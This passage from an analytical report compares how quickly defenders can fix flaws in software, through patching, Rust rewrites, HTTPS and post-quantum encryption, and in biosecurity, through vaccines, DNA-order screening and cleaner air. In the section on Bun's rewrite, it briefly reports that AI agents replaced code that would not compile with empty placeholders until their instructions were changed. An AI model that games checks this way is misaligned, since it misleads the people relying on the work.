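Governments can set deadlines for patching. Under a 2021 directive, US federal agencies generally had two weeks to fix a recently discovered flaw once it appeared on the government's list of flaws under attack. In July 2025, they had one day to fix a flaw in Citrix remote-access devices. The security-ratings firm Bitsight found in 2024 that federal agencies met these deadlines more often than other organizations, which suggests that deadlines work for those who have to obey them. But two weeks would have been too long for PaperCut's customers, while one day leaves little time for testing. Deadlines also don't help owners whose suppliers haven't made a patch.

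Since September 2026, the European Union has required manufacturers to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. From December 2027 they must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Dozens of security experts objected to the reporting rule in 2023 because it would give governments a running list of flaws that have no patch, which somebody could steal or use for spying. That objection is stronger now that a vague description may be enough to find a flaw.

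Another proposal is *differential access*, which means giving defenders an AI model's hacking abilities earlier or more fully than everyone else. A developer might release its weaker tools to anyone, give stronger ones only to users whose identity and work it has checked, and keep the strongest for a small group. Project Glasswing is one example. PHP has benefited from other such programs, including OpenAI's Patch the Planet, through which Calif began auditing PHP on July 30 and reported a working attack on August 11.

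The main objection to giving defenders early access is that attackers can use other models. The PaperCut attacker's agents ran on one from DeepSeek, so the defenders' head start may last only months. Early access also tends to go to organizations that are already capable. In August Madhavapeddy was still publicly asking to join Glasswing, and a trailing-edge company would hardly know how to use the access. Giving it to web hosts and software suppliers makes more sense, because one of them can protect thousands of such companies. Even then, better tools mostly speed up finding flaws and writing fixes. PHP's maintainers had them, and most servers were still unpatched when the attacks began.

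An owner who can't update often has only compensating controls. A filter takes minutes to switch on, and a web host can apply it to every customer, but it stops only the attacks its designers foresaw. Blocking uploads breaks any site that needs them, and taking a server offline is safe but may cost as much as an attack. A bank can close its website for a day while it installs a patch, but the owner of a server running PHP 8.1 has no official patch to wait for, so any stopgap has to last until somebody replaces the software.

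## Replacing the unsafe component instead of patching it

Upgrading a PHP 8.1 server to a newer version restores official fixes, but the newer version will have flaws of the same kind. PHP's core is written in C, which leaves programmers to decide when to release each piece of memory and when it is still safe to use. Both PHP2Shell flaws were use-after-free errors. A patch removes one such error but doesn't stop programmers from making another.

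*Memory-safe* languages rule out most of these mistakes. In Rust, for example, the compiler (the program that turns source code into a runnable program) tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. Replacing C code with Rust therefore removes errors that nobody has found yet.

In the queue model of Cosandal and colleagues, if a team can patch ten flaws a week and receives nine, each flaw stays unpatched for a week on average. Memory errors account for up to 70% of severe vulnerabilities (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026, *IDEAS for TRACTOR*). If the team could prevent that 70%, it would receive only 2.7 flaws a week, and the average wait for a patch would fall to about a day. To do as well by patching faster, the team would have to raise its capacity from ten flaws a week to more than 16.

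Replacing a component usually costs far more than patching it, so owners rarely replace components on a large scale unless they can automate most of the work.

### Encrypting the web

Until about ten years ago, most web pages crossed the internet unencrypted, so anyone on the same Wi-Fi network could read or change them on the way. In 2010 a free browser extension called Firesheep let people in a café take over strangers' Facebook accounts with a couple of clicks. Many sites had encrypted only their login page, which protected the password but not the traffic after login. Serving the whole site over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, protects every page.

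To use HTTPS, a site needs a *certificate*, a file in which an organization that browsers trust confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site. Owners used to buy certificates, install them by hand and remember to replace them before they expired. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated these steps. When a program on the web server requests a certificate, Let's Encrypt sends it a random code. The program puts the code at an agreed address on the site, and Let's Encrypt fetches it to check that whoever runs the program controls the site. Let's Encrypt then issues the certificate within seconds. The certificate lasts 90 days, and the program normally renews it after about 60. A public standard, ACME, defines the messages between the program and Let's Encrypt, so anyone can write software for either end.

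When Let's Encrypt opened, Firefox was loading about 40% of pages over HTTPS. By February 2020 the figure was 81%, and Let's Encrypt served about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 98.6% of human traffic on Cloudflare's network was encrypted in July 2026. That figure counts requests to one company's customers, so it isn't directly comparable with Firefox's.

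Free certificates explain only part of this growth. Cloudflare had begun encrypting its customers' sites at no charge in 2014, many web hosts did the same, and from July 2018 Chrome labeled every unencrypted page "Not secure". Site owners who had ignored years of advice then had customers asking about the warning. Browser makers can also reject any certificate that breaks their rules. They and the certificate issuers have agreed to shorten the longest permitted lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and to 47 in March 2029, which will make renewal by hand impractical. TechnologyChecker still found 283,317 domains with a broken certificate in March 2026.

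HTTPS made it much harder to eavesdrop on ordinary browsing, but it doesn't protect the server. PHP2Shell exploits work just as well over an encrypted connection.

### New code in a safer language

Google wrote a growing share of new Android code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, and left most of the old C and C++ code alone. It described the plan as turning off "the tap of new vulnerabilities" (quoted in Arghire). The plan relies on the observation that flaws are concentrated in new code and decline roughly exponentially as people find them. Google (2024) estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code, depending on the data used. Those ratios correspond to average flaw lifetimes of about 4.1 and 2.5 years, respectively.

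Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown, a security company. By 2024 the number was below 50 (The Hacker News, 2025). These vulnerabilities made up 76% of Android's total in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025.

The number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell by a factor of at least 4.5 in five years, which is within the range that aging alone would produce if nobody had added new ones. Android was still gaining C and C++ code, so the drop is a little larger than one would expect. Other protections may have helped.

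*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust, and fixed it before release. Android's C and C++ code had roughly 1,000 such flaws per million lines. One flaw is a tiny sample, but even with five more, the density in Rust would still be some 800 times lower. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to search it for flaws.

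Rust saved Google's developers time as well. They undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and spent 25% less time reviewing them. Teams choose which language suits which job, so this isn't an experiment, but it helps to explain why Android moved to Rust without a legal deadline. The US government had asked software makers to publish memory safety plans by January 1, 2026, but the security vendor Curtail notes that this was only guidance.

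Google's plan to leave old code alone relies on estimates of how quickly vulnerabilities decline as code ages, and those estimates reflect how hard people used to search for flaws. AI has since found flaws in PHP and the Linux kernel that had survived for years, so the plan may be riskier than the 2024 figures suggest.

### Translating old code

AI has also made old code easier to replace. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company used AI to translate giflib, a C library that reads GIF images, into Rust. The library has only about 3,000 lines, but it handles files from untrusted sources. According to 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, Gemini kept the original function names so that existing programs could use the new version unchanged. Engineers corrected the code that passes memory between Rust and C. Google then ran both versions on more than 30 million real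 GIFs to confirm that the images matched exactly, and fuzzed them for six days.

The fuzzing found two faults in the C original. One, introduced by an earlier patch to giflib, let the program write outside its reserved memory. By the time an outside researcher reported that flaw, Google's servers were already running the Rust version, which did not have it.

A far larger translation took place in May 2026. Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), reports that up to 64 Claude agents translated it into Rust in 11 days for about $165,000 in model fees. He thinks three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner first spent three hours working out conversion rules with the model, then tested them on three files before starting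 on all 1,448. Two more agents checked each piece for mistakes. The first draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed one part at a time. At one stage they replaced code that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders, and Sumner had to change their instructions.

Bun's test suite made more than a million checks and worked for either version because the tests are TypeScript programs that run on Bun. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, but anyone can use the result. *Bun 1.4* (2026) announced the stable release on August 20, 14 weeks after the team adopted the Rust code. The team spent some of that time on new features. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a frustrated user, lists the release dates the team missed and counts more than 5,000 proposed changes still open.

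Rewriting Bun in Rust with AI cost about 31 cents a line. At that price, translating 100 million lines of critical code would cost $31 million in model fees, which is cheap for infrastructure. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that the time people need to review translations is now the bottleneck, and most old libraries lack tests like Bun's. Gergely Orosz, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, says a team also needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

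### Encryption that resists quantum computers

Web encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. Nobody is known to have one, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it if one is built. Patching the encryption later won't protect traffic that has already been recorded.

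The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the timing as an inequality. Let x be the years data must stay secret, y the years migration takes, and z the years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out too early. Suppose medical records must stay private for 15 years, the migration takes five, and the computer arrives in 12. Everything an attacker captures before the migration ends will become readable three to eight years too soon.

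The urgent step is *key agreement*, in which a browser and a server agree on a secret key. The US standards institute NIST published a quantum-resistant method, ML-KEM, in August 2024. Browsers combine it with the older method, so an attacker has to break both. This also guards against mistakes in the new mathematics. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, another candidate method, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. If a server doesn't support ML-KEM, the connection uses only the older method.

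Cloudflare turned on quantum-resistant key agreement for its customers' sites in October 2022, but few connections used it until browsers supported it by default. Users then only had to accept a browser update. InfoQ (2025) reports that 29% of human web traffic used it at the start of 2025. By November, it was used in 52% of connections over TLS 1.3, the newest version of web encryption, according to PPC Land.

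The rest will be slower, because it includes email, company networks, old devices and the connections between Cloudflare and its customers' own servers. Digital signatures, which prove who is at the other end, are also hard to replace. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS238* gives the size of one new kind as 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common type today, and opening one web connection can involve several signatures. Replacing them is less urgent, since an attacker can't use a future computer to impersonate a site in the past.

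A recent US executive order sets a 2030 deadline for migrating to post-quantum cryptography, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*. Cloudflare has moved its own target to 2029 because of advances in quantum hardware and software. In 2025, Britain's cybersecurity agency set deadlines of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest, and the European Union set a 2030 deadline for high-risk systems.

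### What made the work automatable

The table compares these migrations with IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses that has been spreading for about thirty years. IPv6 is a good test of which conditions matter, even though it is not a security fix.

| | Web encryption | New Android code | Post-quantum browsing | IPv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise interface | ACME standard | Rust and C can call each other's functions | Both sides list the methods they support | Public standard |
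| Old and new side by side | Yes | Yes | Yes, combined in one connection | Yes, but operators must run both |
| Who has to act | Hosts, issuers and browser makers | One company | A few browser makers and large networks | Network operators, equipment makers and site owners |
| Cheap check | The browser accepts the certificate | Compiler and tests | The connection works | The connection works |
| Pressure to move | Browser warnings | Developers save time | Government deadlines | Weak |

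Engineers designed IPv6 in the 1990s because the older system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. Yet according to heise's *Cloudflare Report*, IPv6 carried under a third of requests in 2025, even to sites that offer both systems. IPv6 has a precise interface, is easy to check and can run beside IPv4, so those conditions weren't enough to get IPv4 replaced quickly.

Replacement is harder when many separate organizations have to act and few of them gain by going first. A site that adopts HTTPS protects its visitors even if no other site adopts it, but a network that adopts IPv6 still needs IPv4 to reach everyone who hasn't moved. Instead of switching, its operator can put many customers behind one shared IPv4 address. In India, where IPv6 carries more than two-thirds of measured requests, one large mobile operator built a new network around it from 2016. Android needed no deadline,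 and deadlines seem to matter most where owners gain little by moving alone.

While a browser still accepts the old method alongside the new one, an attacker between it and the server may be able to force a *downgrade* to the old one. Switching off the old method is the only way to remove this weakness, but doing so breaks things for anyone who hasn't moved to the new one.

Banks that still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1959, often have no separate specification to test a replacement against, because after decades of changes the program is the only full record of the bank's rules. Mistakes are also expensive. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new system over one weekend, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million.

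### New flaws in rewritten code

Critics object that a rewrite throws away years of small corrections. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, is a good test case. In 2025 its maker, Canonical, replaced the standard basic file commands, the GNU coreutils, with a Rust version called uutils. It then hired the security firm Zellic to audit the new code. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) reports that Zellic found 113 issues, 44 of which received CVEs. In *An update on rust-coreutils*, Canonical says the developers have fixed the vast majority.

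corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* explains the largest group. A command running with full privileges deletes an old file and then creates a new one under the same name. Between the two steps, an attacker who can write to that folder puts a link there that points to the system's password file, and the command overwrites the passwords. Rust's compiler can't detect this, because each step is valid and the danger lies in the gap between them. Other flaws came from small differences in behavior. GNU's version treats the command "kill -1" as incomplete and asks which program to stop, but the Rust version tried to stop every program the user could reach.

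The audit found no memory errors in the Rust code, whereas GNU's tools have had several in recent years. That doesn't prove the Rust code has none, and the GNU tools have had 40 years of bug fixes. Replacing them still looks worthwhile, provided that somebody audits the new code before people depend on it. Canonical could also make the change in stages, because the two sets of commands work side by side. Its 2026 long-term release kept GNU's commands for copying, moving and deleting files, whose Rust versions had the most stubborn problems.

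The uutils developers wrote new programs to imitate old ones. A close translation keeps more of the original behavior but can also carry over old mistakes. Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeTrans* that some kinds of vulnerability persisted when AI models translated C into Rust. Sumner lists 19 regressions in Bun, all since fixed. In one, the agents had copied an error from the Zig code that went one place past the end of a list. The Rust version crashed instead of overwriting other memory, so the error interrupted users but did not help attackers. Comparing the outputs of the old and new versions catches many such differences, and Runtime Verification has added a formal proof for one small part of the Linux kernel.

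Rust also relies on some code that its compiler can't check. Bae (2026) reports in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* that Microsoft researchers using AI found memory errors in Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program includes. Developers can fix the library once, but they then have to rebuild and deliver the programs that contain it, so using Rust doesn't entirely remove the need to patch quickly.

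### The systems left behind

Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably fix them. He singles out internet-connected devices and industrial equipment, which often have no security team and sometimes can't be updated.

As organizations migrate, the machines left behind could become either safer or more dangerous. If an exploit costs $50,000 to build and the number of vulnerable machines falls from a million to ten thousand, the cost per target rises from five cents to $5, and some attackers will lose interest. But AI is making exploits cheaper to build. Organizations also postpone the systems they find hardest to replace, so the remaining machines include some that banks and factories depend on most.

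For such systems, Schneier suggests AI that continuously scans incoming data and blocks attacks before they reach the software. This is a more adaptable version of the filters that protected some PHP and PaperCut servers, and like them it cannot stop attacks it fails to recognize. He also argues that license agreements would have to change before buyers could repair software themselves, since vendors now control when fixes come out. For many devices, permission would not be enough. If a security camera accepts only updates signed by its maker, and the maker has stopped producing them, the owner cannot install even a correct fix.

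## Biosecurity: slow fixes against a self-spreading threat

Defenders against disease mostly have to protect people one at a time, because they can't replace a vulnerable population with a safer version as Google replaced giflib. Their nearest equivalent of a patch is a vaccine, which prepares the immune system to recognize a *pathogen* (a virus, bacterium or other agent that causes disease). They have to notice the threat, design, test, manufacture and deliver a vaccine, and persuade people to take it. Meanwhile, each infected person can infect others without any further work by an attacker.

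### The repair chain for COVID-19

Companies developed the COVID-19 vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine. The table shows days since January 11, 2020, when scientists published the virus's full genetic sequence.

| Step | Date | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in Wuhan report a cluster of pneumonia cases | December 31, 2019 | −11 |
| Scientists publish the genome | January 11, 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle their vaccine's design | January 13 | 2 |
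| The first volunteer receives it | March 16 | 65 |
| Moderna and Pfizer begin large efficacy trials | July 27 | 198 |
| Pfizer announces the first efficacy results | November 9 | 303 |
| Britain authorizes the Pfizer vaccine | December 2 | 326 |
| The first British patient outside a trial receives it | December 8 | 332 |

Design took two days, partly because scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years. A better design tool might have produced a better vaccine but would have saved almost no time. The 238 days between the first volunteer and the first efficacy results made up 73% of the 326 days.

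Trials take so long because researchers have to wait for people to fall ill. Pfizer gave its vaccine to about half of some 43,000 volunteers and a placebo to the rest. By the final analysis, 170 of them had caught COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of cases. A trial twice as large would have reached 170 cases sooner, but computation could not have replaced the trial.

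Even a large trial can miss rare harms. The Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in about one recipient in 100,000, and regulators noticed only after millions of people had received it. A trial that vaccinates 20,000 people has less than a one-in-five chance of including even one case. A vaccine also can't be removed from the body after injection, whereas a software company can withdraw a bad update, as CrowdStrike did.

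Manufacturers saved months by making COVID-19 vaccine doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, while governments carried much of the financial risk. The doses were distributed very unevenly. By the end of 2021, about 58% of the world's people had received at least one dose, compared with about 8% of people in low-income countries.

### What a delay costs

If cases double every five days, they double 20 times in 100 days, which is about a millionfold increase, so ten infected travelers would lead to about ten million cases. No epidemic grows that fast for long, because people stay at home or have already had the disease. While that growth lasts, detecting the outbreak or delivering a vaccine ten days sooner means doing so when there are a quarter as many cases.

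Slowing the spread can matter even more. If isolating sick people lengthens the doubling time from five days to ten, cases grow about a thousand-fold in 100 days instead of a million-fold.

The queue model of Cosandal and colleagues, in which each stage of repair has to outpace the attackers' growth rate κ, leads to the same conclusion. Cases that double every five days have a κ of about 0.14 per day, so each stage would have to take less than about seven days on average. No vaccine program comes close to that speed. Defenders against a fast pathogen therefore have to reduce κ through quarantine, distancing and masks, the compensating controls of public health, to gain the time that a vaccine needs.

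### The 100-day goal

In 2021 Britain launched the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 and G20 governments later endorsed. It calls for a vaccine to be ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of scientists recognizing a pandemic threat. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (Rodriguez-Rincon, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites modeling which suggests that meeting this goal for COVID-19 would have prevented more than 8.3 million deaths. Preventing that many deaths would have required fast production and vaccination as well as fast authorization.

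The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) calls the goal "not yet achievable in many areas". The United States, Britain, Germany and France all cut spending on global health and research in 2025, and the US closed programs for new vaccines and antiviral drugs. According to the secretariat's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0*, most candidate products are stuck at phase 1, the first small trials in people. Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues think the main barriers are often operational. Money, trial sites and agreements between regulators need to be in place before an outbreak, and mostly they aren't.

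On May 15, 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus. By November 29 the country had confirmed 12,366 cases, including 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). Scientists had identified the virus in Uganda in 2007, but there was no approved vaccine for it. The licensed Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, targets a related virus.

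On July 23, Gavi's *The world's first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026) reported that human testing had begun, so the vaccine, from Oxford University and the Serum Institute of India, reached its first volunteer at most 69 days after the outbreak was declared. Progress then slowed. On October 13, *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026), from CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, described an efficacy trial that still needed ethical and regulatory approval. The trial began in late October with Ervebo, which might also give some protection against Bundibugyo. The Oxford vaccine joined the trial on November 30, 199 days after the declaration.

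Moderna and Pfizer had begun their efficacy trials on day 198. The two day counts start from different events, and the Congolese trial has to operate in a region with armed conflict and with far less funding. Still, six years of preparation have not visibly shortened this stage.

Production of the Oxford vaccine ran ahead of testing. The Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses when the vaccine entered the trial, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). The trial is efficient because it enrolls contacts of confirmed patients, who are much more likely to catch the disease than the general public. A similar trial in Guinea in 2015 showed within months that Ervebo worked.

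Updating an existing vaccine can be much quicker. In June 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to adapt their COVID-19 boosters to new variants, and it authorized the updated boosters about two months later, on August 31. It relied on earlier trials of nearly identical vaccines and did not wait for human trial results from the new version. This process resembles a software update, but it works only if someone has already tested the underlying vaccine in large numbers of people.

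### RAND's five asymmetries

In *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Aveggio, Patel and colleagues (2025) conclude that biology now favors attackers. In *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, Turner (2025) summarizes the five factors they considered, one of which favors defenders.

| Asymmetry | Argument | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Pathogens multiply exponentially, while vaccines need testing, approval, manufacture and distribution | Attacker |
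| Cost | Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while defense costs billions and never ends | Attacker |
| Range of threats | An attacker can pick one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a new variant, and choose the time and place | Attacker |
| Tolerance for failure | Attackers can fail and try again, while one defensive failure could be catastrophic | Attacker |
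| Tools and knowledge | Governments, companies and universities have more money and equipment and can work openly | Defender, for now |

The argument about speed holds for pathogens that pass easily between people, as COVID-19 did, but is weaker for others. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so an attack with it would not grow by itself. In 2003 health workers stopped SARS at about 8,000 cases without a vaccine. They could do so because most patients became infectious only once they were visibly ill, which left time to isolate them.

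The cost comparison sets the price of one attack against the price of protecting everybody. A government should instead weigh the cost of defense against the harm it would prevent, including harm from natural epidemics, which will happen whether or not anyone attacks. The attacker's figure also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had ample money and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks in the 1990s caused no known injuries.

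AI may reduce the expertise an attacker needs. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report in August 2026, says that AI is advancing quickly in biology but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

Bundibugyo supports the argument about the range of threats, because defenders had no approved vaccine for it even though one was licensed for a close relative. But few of the 1,500 pathogens spread well enough to cause a pandemic, and those belong to a much smaller number of families. Researchers can therefore prepare a prototype vaccine for each important family and adapt it when a new member appears. Health and defense officials in the study by Rodriguez-Rincon and colleagues put a library of these prototypes among their highest priorities. The Oxford team reached its first volunteer quickly, partly because it reused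 the technology from its COVID-19 vaccine.

Attackers can fail repeatedly only if each failure does them little harm. A hacker can probe a million servers in an afternoon, while somebody who fails at a biological attack may be arrested or infected. Defenders also have more than one chance to stop an attack. Guerra's team proposes nine measures, covering access to information and materials, detection of misuse and deterrence. If each measure independently stopped 30% of attempts, only about 4% would get past all nine. With 25 attempts, though, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 64%, and a skilled group that beat one measure would probably beat several.

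How often people try therefore matters. Twist Bioscience, a large supplier of custom-made DNA, referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). James Diggans, who oversees biosecurity at Twist, thinks the number of people attempting misuse "may be very close to zero". The count can include only orders that looked suspicious. Even so, it is far below the millions of probes that PHP servers received in a day.

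Defenders have better tools and knowledge, but their advantage depends on someone paying to use them, and funding was cut in 2025. AI can help both defenders and attackers. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an early step toward new drugs. The company doesn't make such abilities generally available in its most capable model because they could also help people develop weapons. Guerra would like a similar system for the most easily misused biological data, so that only legitimate scientists could see it. This would slow science, since much of the field depends on open data.

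### Screening DNA orders

Many companies that make DNA to order for laboratories use software to check each order for sequences from toxins or dangerous pathogens. Only a few organizations make this software, so improving it can protect many companies at once. Of all biological defenses, this one comes closest to having a centrally controlled fix.

In fall 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI tools for designing proteins could defeat the screening. Such a tool alters a protein's building blocks while trying to preserve its shape, which Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* likens to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. Horvitz and colleagues generated roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, entirely on computers. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that screening software flagged nearly all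 the original proteins but missed many of the variants.

The team treated the weakness as a zero-day and followed emergency procedures from computer security. It worked confidentially with DNA suppliers and the makers of screening tools for ten months. In *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Microsoft says the resulting patch went to DNA synthesis companies around the world. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the final tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer analysis rated most likely to work. Ten months is much longer than the 71 days the PHP Foundation needed after Calif's report, but nobody was known to be exploiting this weakness.

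*Science* published the study in October 2025 without some of the data. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decides who may see the withheld data. A lasting restriction makes more sense here than the temporary secrecy of coordinated disclosure, because some suppliers may never install the update and outsiders can do little to improve it.

Nobody manufactured the 76,000 variants, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. A later laboratory study used safe proteins as stand-ins and found evidence that current design tools may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and escape the patched software. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues then gave four patched tools a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). Two performed well without further changes. The third missed too much and the fourth raised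 too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better.

This kind of screening looks for resemblance to known threats, so it will become less useful as AI learns to design proteins that resemble nothing in the databases. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which describes a free, privacy-preserving screening system, predicts the same decline. Software that predicts what a protein does would be a better check, but none is ready for use. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins. Suppliers could look for the mark, but it would be there only if the designer used a tool that adds it.

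The bigger gap is in coverage, since a patch does nothing at a company that doesn't screen. Until recently, screening in the United States was voluntary. A policy issued on November 5, 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and tabletop DNA-making machines from approved suppliers, who must verify customers and screen orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the government will phase it in over 340 days. The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers or machines already in laboratories, and it encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to take old machines back. It also gives much of the work to the standards institute NIST without a matching budget.

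NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could use an existing text to close the gap for private buyers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American requirements anyway to keep selling to American customers, much as websites adopted HTTPS under pressure from browser makers.

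The funder Sentinel Bio sets two targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second target covers only suppliers that screen, both could be met while up to 28% of all suppliers still lack full screening or fail the tests. Sentinel Bio also wants public information about screening to stay vague enough that a criminal can't tell which suppliers might let an order through.

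Even perfect screening would be only a compensating control, like the filters in front of PHP servers, and would leave people as vulnerable to the pathogens as before. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can obtain dangerous pathogens in other ways and that such pathogens can arise naturally. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

### Defenses that don't depend on the pathogen

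The closest parallel in public health to replacing C with Rust is clean drinking water. Filters and chlorine protect a city from typhoid, cholera and many other infections without anyone identifying the germs. A water company can do this for everybody from a few treatment plants. Indoor air can't be cleaned centrally in the same way, because each building has its own owner and ventilation.

There is good evidence that cleaning indoor air reduces infection. In a Peruvian hospital, Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward to cages of guinea pigs. Of the animals breathing untreated air, 35% became infected, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps near the ward's ceiling were on. Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy, 316 of which had mechanical ventilation, and estimated that the best-ventilated rooms cut the risk of catching COVID-19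 by at least 74%. The Italian result is less certain than the experiment because schools with newer ventilation may differ in other ways.

Ordinary germicidal lamps can injure skin and eyes, so installers point them away from people. *Far-ultraviolet light*, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, barely penetrates the outer layer of skin, and lamps can shine it into an occupied room within exposure limits. Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that five such lamps reduced the airborne bacteria by 98.4%. They calculated that the lamps had the same effect as replacing the room's air another 184 times an hour. Many classrooms and offices get only a few air changes an hour.

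Protecting a community is much harder than protecting a clean chamber. A randomized trial in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, found that germicidal ultraviolet light in shared areas did not clearly reduce respiratory infections. Residents and staff also meet in bedrooms and corridors. The effects of long-term exposure are still uncertain, and the lamps produce small amounts of ozone, which irritates the lungs.

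A rough calculation shows how much such measures could slow an epidemic if they worked widely. If each infected person infects two others over five days, cases double every five days and grow about a million-fold in 100 days. If half of infections happen in shared buildings and cleaner air prevents 80% of those, each person infects only 1.2 others, and cases grow about 38-fold over the same period. If cleaner air prevents only 40% of infections in those buildings, cases grow about 12,000-fold. That is still a large improvement, but it would not stop an epidemic without other measures.

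Getting building owners to act is a bigger obstacle to cleaner indoor air than cost. If far-ultraviolet lamps cost $500 each and a room needed five, equipping a million rooms would cost $2.5 billion before installation, far less than the losses from COVID-19. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American society that writes ventilation standards, published a standard for controlling airborne infection, but few owners have to follow it. A school that cleans its air should have fewer sick pupils even if no other school does. Clean air is therefore more like HTTPS than IPv6, because owners have some reason to adopt it before others do.

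Protective equipment needs no building work. An N95 respirator must filter out at least 95% of test particles, whatever they are, and reusable models can last for years. At $30 each, respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Respirators help only while people wear them properly. In a trial in Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues (2021) gave villagers free masks and promoted them in several ways, which raised proper use from 13% to 42%. Confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 fell by about 9%. RAND has studied such physical measures for three catastrophic scenarios in which vaccines don't arrive early, including one with a pathogen that spreads quickly between people.

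None of these defenses works against every pathogen. Bundibugyo spreads mainly through contact with the body fluids of sick or dead people, so cleaner air would have done little for Ituri province. Gloves, gowns and safe burials would have done much more.

### Immunity, refusal and evolution

Unlike most software, the human immune system can respond to a pathogen that no one has ever seen, and it remembers the encounter. A first response takes a week or more to reach full strength, while later responses to the same pathogen take only days. A vaccine provides a harmless first encounter, but each recipient's immune system must then build the protection. Older people and people with weakened immune systems often respond less well, and protection can fade.

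People can also refuse a vaccine. The health research group KFF estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 American deaths from COVID-19 between June 2021 and March 2022, when anyone over 12 could get a free dose. Software vendors can install updates automatically, but a doctor needs the patient's consent to vaccinate, and few people would want to change that.

Measles is in effect an n-day, because a vaccine has existed since 1963. If each patient infects 15 others in a population without immunity, the disease keeps spreading until at least 1 − 1/15, or 93%, of people are immune. A fairly small unvaccinated group can therefore leave all its members exposed, and measles has returned across the Americas. Outbreaks are most likely where vaccine refusals cluster, and national averages hide these clusters.

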